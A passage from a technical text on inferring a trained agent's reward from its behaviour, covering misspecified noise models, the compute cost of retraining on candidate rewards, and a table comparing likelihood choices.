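The second observer doesn't need to know how long training lasted. Assuming ηT = 20 instead of 10 halves both inferred gaps and leaves their ratio at 100, which is the same effect as a wrong β. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this: a noise model that recovers the ordering when it is correct still recovers it under an error if and only if that error is equivalent to changing the true reward without changing the ordering. In tasks with several steps, a wrong training length usually isn't equivalent to rescaling the reward. The observer can then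 save snapshots during the simulated training and treat its length as another unknown.

The compute needed for retraining grows quickly. Training on 32 candidate rewards with ten seeds each takes 320 runs. A reward with two unknown numbers and 32 values for each would take 10,240. Retraining is therefore realistic for small simulated tasks, or for choosing between a few hypotheses about a larger agent. A network that takes θ as an input needs only one run per seed, though each run has to cover all the candidates.

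| Likelihood | What the observer must know | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a fitted β | The environment | Solving the task for each candidate | Can get the ordering or the best policy wrong |
| The agent's exploration rule, or a mixture with a softmax | How the agent explores | Solving the task for each candidate | Treats repeated mistakes as independent |
| Distribution over whole policies | The environment and a value for β | An approximation for each candidate | Its prior may not match the mistakes training causes |
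| One network for all candidates | The algorithm and its settings | One long training run per seed | May make different mistakes from an agent trained on one reward |
| Retraining on each candidate | The algorithm, its settings and the starting policy | One training run per candidate and seed | Limited to a few candidates |

The training-based likelihoods also depend on details that training records may leave out, such as the clipping bounds, the rescaling of advantages and the number format. An observer who gets these details wrong is again using a misspecified noise model, and the error is harder to notice because the model is more complex.

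An observer who can simulate the training can check for such errors beforehand. They train a few agents on known rewards with slightly different settings, infer the rewards using the proposed likelihood, and compare them with the true ones. If ordinary variation in the settings changes how the inferred reward ranks policies, the likelihood is too sensitive to training settings to use on an agent whose exact settings are unknown.

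Even a perfect likelihood can't recover the size of a greedy agent's action gaps (the differences in value between its best action and the others), because the agent's choices are equally likely under rewards that differ only in those sizes. A softmax with a finite β instead favours rewards with larger gaps.
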